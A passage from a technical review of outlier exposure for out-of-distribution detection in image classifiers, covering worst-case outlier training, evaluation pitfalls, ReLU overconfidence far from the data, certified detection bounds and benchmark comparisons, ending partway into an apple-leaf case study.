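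Changing the architecture or the score did not solve the problem. With AlexNet, an older and smaller network, the share of scenes detected fell from 10.7% to 8.1%. With ODIN, a post-hoc score that rescales the logits and slightly alters each image before scoring it, it fell from 13.3% to 7.1%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in 2022 with a much more accurate network. The table below gives FPR95, which here is the share of outliers accepted. The published table lists the ordinary classifier's values in the wrong columns, so its figures below come from the table where that classifier first appears.

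| Test outliers | No outliers in training | SVHN as outliers |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (auxiliary source) | 48.3% | 0.03% |
| Classrooms | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.9% | 60.6% |
| Tiny Images | 60.5% | 55.9% |
| OpenImages | 66.4% | 65.5% |
| Faces | 83.8% | 76.5% |
| Smooth noise | 62.6% | 41.3% |
| Uniform noise | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Mean without house numbers | 66.4% | 63.7% |

The mean improved by less than three percentage points. Outlier exposure with Tiny Images as auxiliary outliers had lowered the mean to 8.3% on a similar group of test sets. The large gain on smooth noise may come from the soft, blurry areas in many of SVHN's house-number photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues say that detection did not consistently extend to outliers without features like those in SVHN.

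On uniform noise, FPR95 got worse but AUROC rose from 87.7% to 91.3%. FPR95 depends on a single threshold, and the network probably gave most noise images a confidence just above it, lower than for most CIFAR-10 images but not low enough to reject them.

With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the mean FPR95 across the test sets other than SVHN fell from 81.6% to 73.9%, but all of the improvement came from the smooth noise set. On the four photographic test sets, the mean rose from 81.2% to 82.0%.

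The choice of score can limit how badly such a network does on other outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained an in-or-out head on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, sharing features with the classifier. It separated those two datasets perfectly but averaged an AUROC of 54% on the five other photographic test sets, close to guessing. Multiplying its output by the class confidence raised the average to 87%. An ordinary classifier scored about the same (86%), so training on SVHN had added almost nothing on these test sets.

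Using images from Lee's GAN instead of house numbers helped more. Adding a penalty on similarity between the images in each generated batch, to make them more varied, raised the share of Tiny ImageNet images caught from 35.0% to 44.8% and of scenes from 39.1% to 49.1%. But it lowered the share of house numbers caught from 25.4% to 13.2%.

### Training on the worst cases nearby

If the auxiliary outliers cover too little, one can move them during training to places where the network is still confident. Wang and colleagues do this with Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning (DAL), the method that came out of their bound for outlier exposure. It considers every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the auxiliary one and trains on the worst:

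$$\min_w\; R_{\text{in}}(w) + \lambda R_\rho(w), \qquad R_\rho(w) = \sup_{D':\,W(D',\,D_{\text{aux}})\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\big[\ell_{\text{out}}(w;x)\big]$$

where $\ell_{\text{out}}$ is the uniform-output loss. With the same symbols as in the earlier bound, the trained network $\hat w$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$R_{\text{in}}(\hat w) + \lambda R_{\text{test}}(\hat w) \le \min_w\big[R_{\text{in}}(w)+\lambda R_\rho(w)\big] + \lambda L\max(W-\rho,\,0) + \varepsilon(n,m)$$

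The last term shrinks as the datasets grow. The middle term was previously $\lambda L W$. If the auxiliary and test outliers are 12 units apart, this term falls from $12\lambda L$ to $2\lambda L$ when ρ is 10, and is zero once ρ reaches 12.

A large ρ raises the first term, because the network must then handle harder outliers. If the search can reach the labelled images, the two losses require contradictory outputs. Wang and colleagues found that training could fail when ρ was 100 and the search took large steps. Nobody knows the distance to future outliers in advance, so users can't choose ρ from the bound.

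Searching through all possible distributions is impossible, but an equivalent form of the problem lets each outlier move separately at a price of γ per unit of distance. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the features of a batch of auxiliary outliers and add a little random noise.
2. Take ten gradient steps that increase the outlier loss minus γ times the distance moved.
3. Raise γ if the outliers moved further than ρ on average, and lower it if they moved less.
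4. Update the network on the labelled images and the moved features.

The search takes less compute because it changes features instead of pixels. The guarantee then holds only approximately, because distances in feature space change as the network trains.

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, change the pixels instead. Their method, DivOE, leaves part of each outlier batch alone and repeatedly updates the rest:

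$$x' \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(x' + a\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'}\ell_{\text{out}}(x'))\big)$$

The gradient shows which pixel changes would make the network more confident, a is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps the image within a distance ε of the original. The changes are too small to turn a teapot into a cat, so the image remains an outlier. They could erase a fine texture or compression pattern that the network relies on, but they cannot add new kinds of image, so a very narrow source, such as one with only house numbers, would probably stay narrow.

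When Zhu and colleagues used DivOE to alter the whole batch, detection could become worse than with plain outlier exposure, and a very large ε removed most of DivOE's benefit. With smaller outlier sets, DivOE still performed better than methods that only select outliers from the set.

DOE, from *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (2023), temporarily changes the network's weights instead of the images. Changing a weight can have the same effect on later layers as changing the input. For example, if a weight of 2 multiplies a pixel value of 0.5, raising the weight to 2.2 gives the same result as raising the pixel to 0.55.

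To find a harmful change, DOE multiplies all the logits by a factor σ and measures how quickly the outlier loss changes at σ = 1. This slope is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x')\Big(p(k\mid x')-\frac{1}{K}\Big)$$

The slope is zero when all the logits are equal and about 2.8 for logits of 4, 1, 0 and −1. DOE looks for weight changes that make the squared slope large. It then updates the original weights using the classification loss of the unchanged network and the outlier loss of the altered one. DOE starts with a warm-up period of ordinary outlier exposure, and it uses a running average to keep the weight change from jumping between batches.

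These are the average FPR95 values (the share of outliers accepted) in two sets of experiments. Wang and colleagues used the 80 Million Tiny Images as auxiliary outliers, while Zhu and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet:

| Method | CIFAR-10, Tiny Images | CIFAR-100, Tiny Images | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 4.7% | 43.1% | 13.8% | 27.7% |
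| DOE | 4.0% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 30.7% |
| DAL | 2.7% | 29.7% | not tested | not tested |
| DivOE | not tested | not tested | 11.7% | 24.8% |

DAL has the largest gain on CIFAR-100, but the gain varies between outlier test sets. The FPR95 fell from 46.7% to 19.4% on house numbers, but only from 54.3% to 49.4% on scenes from Places365. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100, a near outlier, DAL reduced the FPR95 from 29.4% to 25.5%, while with DOE it was 29.8%.

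DivOE's gains are smaller but more consistent. On ImageNet, it reduced FPR95 from 61.9% to 60.1%. As printed, its objective adds the average loss on altered outliers to the average loss on unaltered ones, so the same λ gives outliers about twice the total weight. Some of the improvement could come from this extra weight.

DOE can reduce accuracy. In Zhu's experiments, DOE's accuracy was 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 71.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.5% and 75.4% for outlier exposure. Adding DivOE to DOE reduced the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 30.7% to 20.3% without lowering accuracy further.

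All these experiments started with fairly varied collections of photographs. They show that worst-case training can extend a reasonable outlier set, but none tests whether it would help a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with only house numbers as outliers.

### Putting the same source on both sides

A more direct remedy is to make the source useless as a cue. If a network is trained to classify a dog from Tiny ImageNet as a dog and to treat a teapot from Tiny ImageNet as an outlier, it has to separate the two by what they show, not by how Tiny ImageNet images were resized or compressed.

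Earlier out-of-distribution benchmarks usually treated one whole dataset as known and another as unknown, although some images in the second showed known classes. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) introduced benchmarks that sort images by what they depict. Their training data include an unlabelled mixture of known classes and outliers.

*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* sorts that mixture with a method called PSA. It first trains on labelled data for 30 epochs and records the logit-based score of Liu and colleagues for every labelled image. It then divides the unlabelled images into three groups in each epoch:

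- **Known.** An image that scores above 90% of the labelled images joins the training set under its predicted class.
- **Outlier.** On CIFAR-10, an image that scores below 70% of the labelled images gets the uniform target. On CIFAR-100, it must score below 90% of them.
- **Uncertain.** PSA leaves out everything in between.

Another loss term pulls together the features of images from the same class and treats all selected outliers as one extra group. PSA then trains the network again on the final selection.

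The experiments used Tiny ImageNet as the unlabelled mixture and averaged the results over six test sets. The FPR95 (the share of outliers accepted) was:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure on the whole mixture | 50.5% | 80.1% |
| UDG, filtering by k-means clusters | 36.2% | 75.5% |
| ETOOD, filtering by optimal transport | 22.8% | 76.9% |
| PSA | 13.1% | 60.4% |

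An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an FPR95 of 46.0%, so plain outlier exposure did worse than training without outliers. Outlier exposure trained the network to be uncertain about Tiny ImageNet dogs, but the benchmark counts dogs as in-distribution whichever dataset they come from. A test that treated all of Tiny ImageNet as unknown would have counted that uncertainty as correct.

When PSA had no group for uncertain images, which it normally leaves out, its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 13.1% to 20.5%. The thresholds matter even more. When an image had to score above only 60% of the labelled images to count as known, and below 90% of them to count as an outlier, the FPR95 was 85.3%. This was probably because too many outliers entered the training set as examples of known classes.

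PSA is weak on near outliers because it relies on the network's own predictions. If the network classifies a leopard as a cat with high confidence, PSA will label the leopard "cat" and train on it. PSA also treats many known images as outliers. On CIFAR-10, if the known images in the mixture had the same scores as the labelled ones, PSA would use 10% of them correctly, discard 60% and treat 30% as outliers. In practice, these shares change as the network learns.

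### How an evaluation can hide the problem

Including the auxiliary source in the average can make a failure look like a success. In Lee's experiment, the CIFAR-10 classifier caught an average of 11% of outliers across all four test sets before training on SVHN and 31% afterwards. With SVHN excluded, the average fell from 10% to 8%. PSA's six test sets include Tiny ImageNet, so its average probably overstates how well it would handle outliers from a new source.

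Two datasets with different names may still share photographs, categories or a preparation script. The best-known example is the CIFAR datasets, whose images come from 80 Million Tiny Images.

Test outliers that show known classes can also make a worse detector rank above a better one. Suppose that 20% of the supposed outliers show known classes. A detector that judged content perfectly and accepted 95% of known-class images would accept 19% of the supposed outliers, so its FPR95 would be 19%. A detector that only recognised which dataset an image came from could score 0% and rank higher.

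Known classes among the auxiliary outliers can raise the measured score in the same way if the outlier test set comes from a similar source and also contains known classes. The loss then trains the network to reject familiar objects when they come from an unfamiliar dataset, and each rejection counts as correct in the test.

One can check this by testing the network on pictures of known classes from a different collection, like those in the widened ImageNet test of Zhang and colleagues. If an ordinary classifier gives these pictures high confidence and the network trained on outliers gives them low confidence, the second network is probably relying on where the pictures came from. The comparison should include only pictures that both networks classify correctly, because low confidence is reasonable when the prediction is wrong.

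### Testing on sources the network has never seen

The most useful test is to hold out whole outlier sources. Holding out some images from every source would leave the cues of each source in the training data. With four sources, the test works as follows:

1. Prepare all the images in the same way as the labelled data. Remove known classes, and remove duplicates across sources.
2. Train an ordinary classifier and measure its FPR95 on each source.
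3. Fine-tune a copy with three of the sources as auxiliary outliers, using a fixed λ, and keep the fourth for testing.
4. Measure the FPR95 on new images from the three training sources and on the held-out source.
5. Repeat until every source has been the held-out one.

For each network, the reduction in FPR95 on the held-out source can then be divided by the reduction on the training sources. A ratio near one means that the improvement carries over to new sources, and a ratio near zero means that the network has mostly learned to recognise its auxiliary data. The CIFAR-10 experiments of Bitterwolf and colleagues give an idea of the range, although each network had only one training source:

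| Auxiliary outliers | Reduction on the training source | Mean reduction elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 48.3 points | 2.6 points | 0.05 |
| OpenImages | 60.3 points | 37.8 points | 0.63 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 54.6 points | 56.4 points | 1.03 |

The ratio should accompany the results for each source, because an average can hide a failure on near outliers. With OpenImages, the FPR95 fell from 50% to zero on classrooms but only from 60% to 54% on CIFAR-100. The ratio also means little when the ordinary classifier already catches nearly all outliers, because there is little left to gain.

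The four runs take ten epochs each, or 40 in total, which is less than half the training time of the original CIFAR classifier. If the ratio is low, the first things to check are whether the images were prepared differently and how varied the outliers are. DAL or DivOE would add settings to tune, and neither has been shown to compensate for a source as narrow as SVHN.

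## Does low confidence hold far from the training data?

Outlier exposure doesn't guarantee low confidence far from the training data. In a standard ReLU network, confidence approaches 100% as inputs move away from the data in almost every direction. This matters less for images than for unbounded measurements because pixel values have a fixed range. The more serious problem for images is that a small deliberate change to an outlier can restore high confidence. Some methods offer guarantees against one or both problems, but most of them change the network's architecture.

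### One logit outgrows the rest

ReLU, the activation function in most of the networks discussed so far, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove what this implies for confidence:

1. For any given input, some units in the network are on and the others output zero. While this pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies by constants and adds constants, so every logit is an affine function of the input, $f_k(x) = v_k\cdot x + a_k$.
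2. The number of on-off patterns is finite, so the input space splits into finitely many regions with flat sides. Some of them must extend to infinity.
3. Multiply an input x by a growing factor α, which traces a straight line away from zero. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and return to it later. After finitely many crossings, it stays in the same region for good.
4. In that last region, the gap between logits j and k is $\alpha\,(v_j - v_k)\cdot x + (a_j - a_k)$. The first part grows with α and the second doesn't. The class with the steepest logit pulls ahead without limit, and its probability tends to 1.

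The proof assumes that no two classes have identical slopes $v_k$ within a region. Two classes can still tie for the steepest logit in particular directions, but the probability of choosing such a direction at random is zero.

Suppose a network has one input, two classes and, for every x above 5, logits of 0.2x and 0.1x + 1:

| x | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
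| Logit 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Confidence | 50% | 73% | 98% | 99.99% |

An auxiliary outlier at x = 10 already gets a uniform output, so its gradient is zero and it doesn't bring the slopes closer together. Outliers further out would help, but even if they cut the difference in slope to 0.001, confidence would still pass 99% at around x = 5,000. Only exactly equal slopes would prevent this. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent it either, because dividing the logits by a constant only moves the point where confidence passes 99% further out.

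### Outliers near the data

*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) applies this result to the uniform-output loss. Lee and colleagues had hoped that low confidence on outliers near the known data would extend to everything beyond them. To test this, Vernekar and colleagues drew two classes from Gaussian distributions centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), placed auxiliary outliers close around them, and trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 units. On a test square 100 units wide, the network was highly confident about many points far from both classes. A network with a reject class, trained on the same data, correctly rejected the distant test points.

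The theorem may explain why. For the first network to stay uncertain at any distance, its steepest logits must have equal slopes in every unbounded region. The second network only needs its reject logit to be the steepest, which makes the rejection more confident with distance. Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't guarantee this.

When the auxiliary outliers covered the whole square, both networks worked. Lee's own two-dimensional network also stayed uncertain across a square of the same size, probably because its outliers filled a square 40 units wide. Neither experiment tested points beyond the square, and no finite sample can cover an unbounded space.

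Networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs have an upper limit, showed the same problem in a milder form.

### Images live in a box

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images with pixel values between 0 and 1, because they can't move arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until their ordinary classifiers reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range, but after Hein and colleagues moved them back into it, at least 98.7% still received a confidence above 95%. Limiting pixel values to the valid range therefore does little to prevent high confidence on noise in a network trained without outliers.

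More realistic changes often have the opposite effect. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets with shifts such as corrupted photographs and sketches. The easier it was to tell the test data from the training data, the closer the predictions came to the best single output for all inputs. For a classifier, this output gives each class a probability equal to its frequency, so it is uniform when all classes are equally common. Unfamiliar inputs produced shorter feature vectors in the later layers, so the network's constant terms determined most of the output.

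This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about inputs that grow without limit, because the supporting theory of Kang and colleagues covers only inputs of length at most one. The tendency they found helps explain why softmax confidence works as a baseline, but it has exceptions, including deliberately perturbed inputs.

The theorem doesn't automatically extend to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in newer architectures. Still, in *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found that a GELU network diverged from the function it was meant to learn on both sides of the training data.

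Layer normalisation, which rescales the values within a layer to a standard spread, has a stronger effect. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded at any distance from the training data. But bounded outputs can still give high confidence. With ten classes, a logit 10 higher than each of the others gives a confidence of 99.96%. The proof also assumes training with squared error, so it is only weak evidence about classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

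### Density models with a guarantee

*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) builds the formula for the ideal output after outlier exposure into the classifier. The method, CCU, takes class probabilities from an ordinary network and estimates the in-distribution and outlier densities, each with a mixture of 100 Gaussians. Training fits the network and both mixtures together and keeps every outlier Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest in-distribution one. Wider Gaussians fall off more slowly, so the outlier density always dominates far from the data, and the output becomes uniform however confident the ordinary network is.

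In a one-dimensional example with one Gaussian of each kind, both are centred at zero, with widths 1 and 2. With ten classes, λ = 1 and a network that is always 100% confident, the combined confidence is 70% at the centre, 16% at a distance of 3 and 10.02% at a distance of 5. For real data, Meinke and Hein derive an explicit distance from the training data beyond which no class probability exceeds 1/K by more than a chosen margin.

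They also derive an upper bound on CCU's confidence throughout a region around any point. They picked regions around random noise images where CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1/K, then searched those regions for inputs that each method would classify with high confidence. With outlier exposure, on all five training sets, the search around every noise image found an input that the network classified with more confidence than the median familiar image. The search never found such an input with CCU.

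CCU detected ordinary out-of-distribution inputs about as well as outlier exposure did, but it was somewhat less accurate at classification. Its error on CIFAR-100 was 25.9%, compared with 24.7% for outlier exposure and 23.3% for ordinary training.

A density model can also be fitted to a network's features. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts how single cells respond to interventions, relies on a theorem that such a density falls to zero far from the training data. As an input moves away in almost any direction, its ReLU features keep growing, and under mild conditions they leave the regions where the density is high.

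### Training on the worst case

A network that gives low confidence on an outlier may still give high confidence on a nearly identical input. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give uniform outputs on noise images, and its average confidence on new noise was 10.0%, the lowest possible with ten classes. When they searched slightly altered versions of each image for ones that raised the network's confidence, the average rose to 98.5%.

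Worst-case training replaces the loss on each outlier with the highest loss in its neighbourhood:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell_{\text{out}}(x'+\delta)\Big]$$

Here δ may change each pixel value by at most ε. The version that Hein and colleagues tested, ACET, reduced the average confidence after the search to 11.2%, with no loss of accuracy. Training on noise also lowered the average confidence on house numbers, from 80.0% to 26.3%, but on CIFAR-100 images, which are more like the training data, the average stayed at 76.4%.

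Worst-case training doesn't guarantee low confidence, because it only approximates the maximum confidence, and a better search may find an input with higher confidence. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, found ACET and ATOM much less robust than earlier tests had suggested. For their retrained CIFAR-10 networks, the AUROC on perturbed house numbers was 4.6% with ACET, 24.1% with ATOM and 0.0% with outlier exposure.

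### Certified bounds around outliers

A certificate bounds the network's confidence for every permitted change to an input, so there is no need to search for the worst one. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, use interval bound propagation, which gives each pixel a range and computes the resulting range of every unit, layer by layer. If a unit computes $2x_1 - x_2$, with $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its value must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. At the last layer, the ranges limit how much any logit can exceed another. With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence is at most about 23%.

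Their training method, GOOD, minimises these limits on auxiliary outliers. In the table, the found AUROC is measured after searching for the most confident version of each outlier, and the guaranteed AUROC is a lower limit that holds for every permitted change to the outliers. Each pixel could change by up to 0.03 for SVHN and by up to 0.01, which is hardly visible, for CIFAR-10.

| Known classes | Test outliers | Method | Accuracy | Ordinary AUROC | Found AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
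|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 100.0% | 62.5% | 0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | GOOD | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GOOD | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |

The SVHN result is close to ideal. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee lowers ordinary AUROC by nearly seven points, even though GOOD certified only the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch. Certifying all of them lowered ordinary AUROC to 70.0%, probably because the auxiliary data still contained some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. CCU's guaranteed AUROC was zero on every test set in this comparison because its Gaussian mixtures are too crude to give useful limits around photographs.

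The ranges grow looser with each layer, so GOOD needs a fairly shallow network. As a result, even the uncertified CIFAR-10 classifier in the table reaches only about 91% accuracy, while standard networks reach 95%. GOOD also doesn't solve the far-field problem, because its certificates cover only the neighbourhoods of particular images.

### A certified discriminator beside the classifier

Meinke and colleagues avoid the loss of accuracy by certifying only a small discriminator that separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. Their method, ProoD, builds in the same ideal-output formula as CCU, but the discriminator supplies $\hat p(i\mid x)$, the weight on the class prediction, and any classifier can supply the prediction. The classifier's class probabilities cannot exceed 1, so an upper bound on $\hat p(i\mid x)$ also limits the final confidence. If $\hat p(i\mid x)$ provably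 stays below 0.2 around an outlier, the confidence with ten classes stays below 28%. Meinke and colleagues train the discriminator first, freeze it, and then train the classifier with the outlier exposure loss on the combined output.

The same design solves the far-field problem, in which growing features make ordinary networks overconfident. ReLU features are never negative, and Meinke and colleagues force all the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. As an input moves away from the training data, at least one feature keeps growing (a condition that held wherever they checked it), so the discriminator's logit falls without limit and the output becomes uniform.

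The permitted change in these results is 0.01 per pixel value:

| Known classes | Test outliers | Accuracy, outlier exposure | Accuracy, ProoD | AUROC, outlier exposure | AUROC, ProoD | Guaranteed AUROC, ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 94.9% | 95.0% | 97.3% | 98.3% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 77.3% | 77.2% | 92.3% | 91.5% | 19.7% |
| Nine animal types (ImageNet) | Flowers | 97.1% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 57.5% |

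Accuracy and ordinary detection hardly change, and the extra memory is less than a third of the classifier's. The guarantees on SVHN are much weaker than GOOD's, partly by choice. On its own, the CIFAR-10 discriminator had a guaranteed AUROC of 65.6% on SVHN but an ordinary AUROC of only 72.6%. Meinke and colleagues shifted its logit by 3, which multiplies the odds of "in-distribution" by about 20. The shift kept ordinary detection strong but weakened the guarantee.

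A deployed detector needs a confidence threshold for accepting images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, neither ProoD nor any other method of the time could guarantee a useful upper limit on the share of perturbed outliers accepted.

### Work since 2023

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to certify detection for any architecture without further training. The certificates hold for changes limited in total size instead of at each pixel. The paper reports average improvements over earlier approaches, across all detection measures, of about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100.

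ACET and ATOM protect only against outliers altered to look like familiar inputs. Familiar inputs can also be altered to look like outliers, and a system that rejects altered road signs is of little use. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) trains on worst-case versions of both groups. Its average AUROC was higher than the next best method's by 3.15 points on unaltered images, 6.79 on perturbed outliers and 8.99 on perturbed familiar images. These are measured results without certified guarantees.

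*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) introduces ROSS, a detector that does not change the trained network. ROSS adds random noise to several copies of an input, takes the median of their scores, and raises that median if it is already high and the copies agree. It beat earlier methods by up to 40 AUROC points on perturbed inputs, again without a formal guarantee. Each noisy copy needs its own pass through the network, so combining ROSS with outlier exposure would take more compute than outlier exposure alone, which needs only one pass.

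## What does the method gain over its rivals, and what does it cost?

On small images, outlier exposure detects near outliers better than methods that train without outside data, though part of its lead comes from test images that resemble the outside data. It has little or no advantage on far outliers, and on the full ImageNet task the best post-hoc scores clearly beat it. It adds little to training time and nothing to test time. Its most worrying drawback is lower accuracy on blurred or restyled images of the known classes, a drop that doesn't show up in ordinary test accuracy.

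### Small images

OpenOOD v1.5 (2023) holds the network, training schedule and test sets constant across about 40 methods. For its smaller tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network three times per method, for 100 epochs each. For the CIFAR sets, they built an auxiliary outlier set, TIN-597, by taking the 800 ImageNet classes not in Tiny ImageNet and removing 203 related to CIFAR classes. For the 200-class version of ImageNet, they used the other 800 classes as outliers.

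Wan and colleagues followed the same protocol in 2026 and added newer methods to the comparison. Their CIFAR results for outlier exposure match the 2023 ones to the second decimal, so they probably come from the same runs and are not a replication. The table gives the AUROC for some of the methods they compared. T2FNorm uses no outside data and rescales feature vectors during training, while OCL trains a reject class on the auxiliary outliers.

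| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 80.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| T2FNorm | 92.8% | 97.0% | 79.8% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 93.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 81.4% | 84.5% | 88.2% |
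| OCL | 94.8% | 96.7% | 88.9% | 83.7% | 84.2% | 89.8% |

Training on outliers helps most with near outliers. On CIFAR-100, it reached an average AUROC of 88.3% on the two near test sets, about seven points above the best method without outside data (81.5%). But Zhang and colleagues attribute this lead to the similarity between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two test sets, which share no classes but both come from ImageNet. The other test set is CIFAR-10, which outlier exposure hardly helped CIFAR-100 classifiers detect in earlier experiments. If the AUROC on CIFAR-10 stayed at around 80%, the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet would have to be about 97% to produce that average. The lead may therefore be weak evidence of how well the method detects near outliers from a new source.

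T2FNorm does better than outlier exposure on far outliers in all three tasks, without using any outside data. On ImageNet-200, even plain softmax confidence does better than outlier exposure. ASH, a post-hoc score that removes most of the values in a late layer before computing the logits, reached 93.9% there in 2023.

The choice of network matters as much as the choice of method. When Wan and colleagues replaced the 18-layer network with a Wide Residual Network, outlier exposure's FPR95 (the share of outliers accepted) fell from 54.8% to 36.3% on far outliers for CIFAR-100. This drop is as large as the gap between the best and worst methods in their table for the 18-layer network.

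Post-hoc scores can also replace softmax confidence after outlier exposure. Wan and colleagues tried nine on the CIFAR-100 network. Eight improved the AUROC on far outliers, by up to three points, but seven lowered it on near outliers. These results are more mixed than their claim that networks trained this way do worse with other scores. The energy score improved both, raising the AUROC from 81.4% to 84.1% on far outliers and from 88.3% to 88.4% on near ones. It also takes very little computation, so it is worth trying first.

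Many studies of outlier exposure test on scenes and textures, and *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) objects that these are mostly far outliers and less representative of practical use. The CIFAR-10 test of Shen and colleagues is of this kind. Outlier exposure had an average FPR95 of 13.8%, compared with 19.6% for the best post-hoc score, Mahalanobis++, which measures distances between rescaled features. The individual test sets give a different picture:

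| Test outliers | Outlier exposure | Mahalanobis++ | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 21.8% | 15.7% | 53.2% |
| Places365 | 44.9% | 45.3% | 40.2% |
| iSUN | 0.0% | 18.6% | 34.6% |
| LSUN, resized | 0.0% | 16.6% | 28.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 1.0% | 1.5% | 8.1% |

Nearly all of the advantage over Mahalanobis++ comes from iSUN and the resized LSUN images. Zhang and colleagues left resized LSUN out of their benchmark because artefacts in its images make detection trivial. A perfect result on it therefore doesn't show that the network recognises unfamiliar content.

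### The full ImageNet task

Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier exposure on the 1,000-class ImageNet classifier because they had trouble finding auxiliary outliers that didn't overlap with the test outliers, and no method that trains on outliers had yet worked at that scale. Among the methods they did test, ASH did best, with an AUROC of 78.2% on near outliers and 95.7% on far ones. Training with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image, raised these to 82.2% and 96.1%.

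Two newer studies make a rough comparison possible. Shen and colleagues tested outlier exposure on a 50-layer network. Zou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GAFD-CC*, tested post-hoc scores on the same architecture. Both used iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures as test outliers. The table gives the average FPR95 on these four sets, again as the share of outliers accepted:

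| Experiments | Method | Retrains the network on outliers? | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Softmax confidence | no | 75.2% |
| Shen and colleagues | Outlier exposure | yes | 61.9% |
| Shen and colleagues | Mahalanobis++ | no | 49.5% |
| Shen and colleagues | RecOE | yes | 36.3% |
| Zou and colleagues | Softmax confidence | no | 65.1% |
| Zou and colleagues | ReAct | no | 30.7% |
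| Zou and colleagues | GAFD-CC | no | 28.8% |

ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing the score. GAFD-CC combines the energy score with the distance between an image's features and the average for its predicted class.

The two softmax results differ by ten points, so the two halves of the table aren't directly comparable. But GAFD-CC lowered the FPR95 by 36 points from its own baseline, while outlier exposure lowered it by only 13. Within Shen's experiments, Mahalanobis++ also beat outlier exposure by 12 points, although it used a less accurate network (68.7% against 75.9%). On this task, there is little reason to choose plain outlier exposure. RecOE, which lowered the FPR95 by 39 points, is a stronger candidate, though much of that gain seemed to come from its score.

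Neither study establishes how well these methods handle near outliers. Shen and colleagues count the two scene collections as near outliers, whereas OpenOOD uses new classes that are difficult for existing detectors. Zou and colleagues also tested ImageNet-O, which contains images from unknown classes, chosen because ImageNet classifiers label them confidently. GAFD-CC accepted 87% of these images, and softmax confidence accepted all of them.

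### A test on apple leaves

Shah's apple-leaf classifier is a useful check outside the usual datasets. It starts from an 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, and its auxiliary outliers came from ImageNet-O. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers, with flowers as the near outliers because they look most like leaves. Except for balanced accuracy, the columns give the AUROC:

| Method | Outliers in training? | Balanced accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
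|---|---|---|---|---|---|
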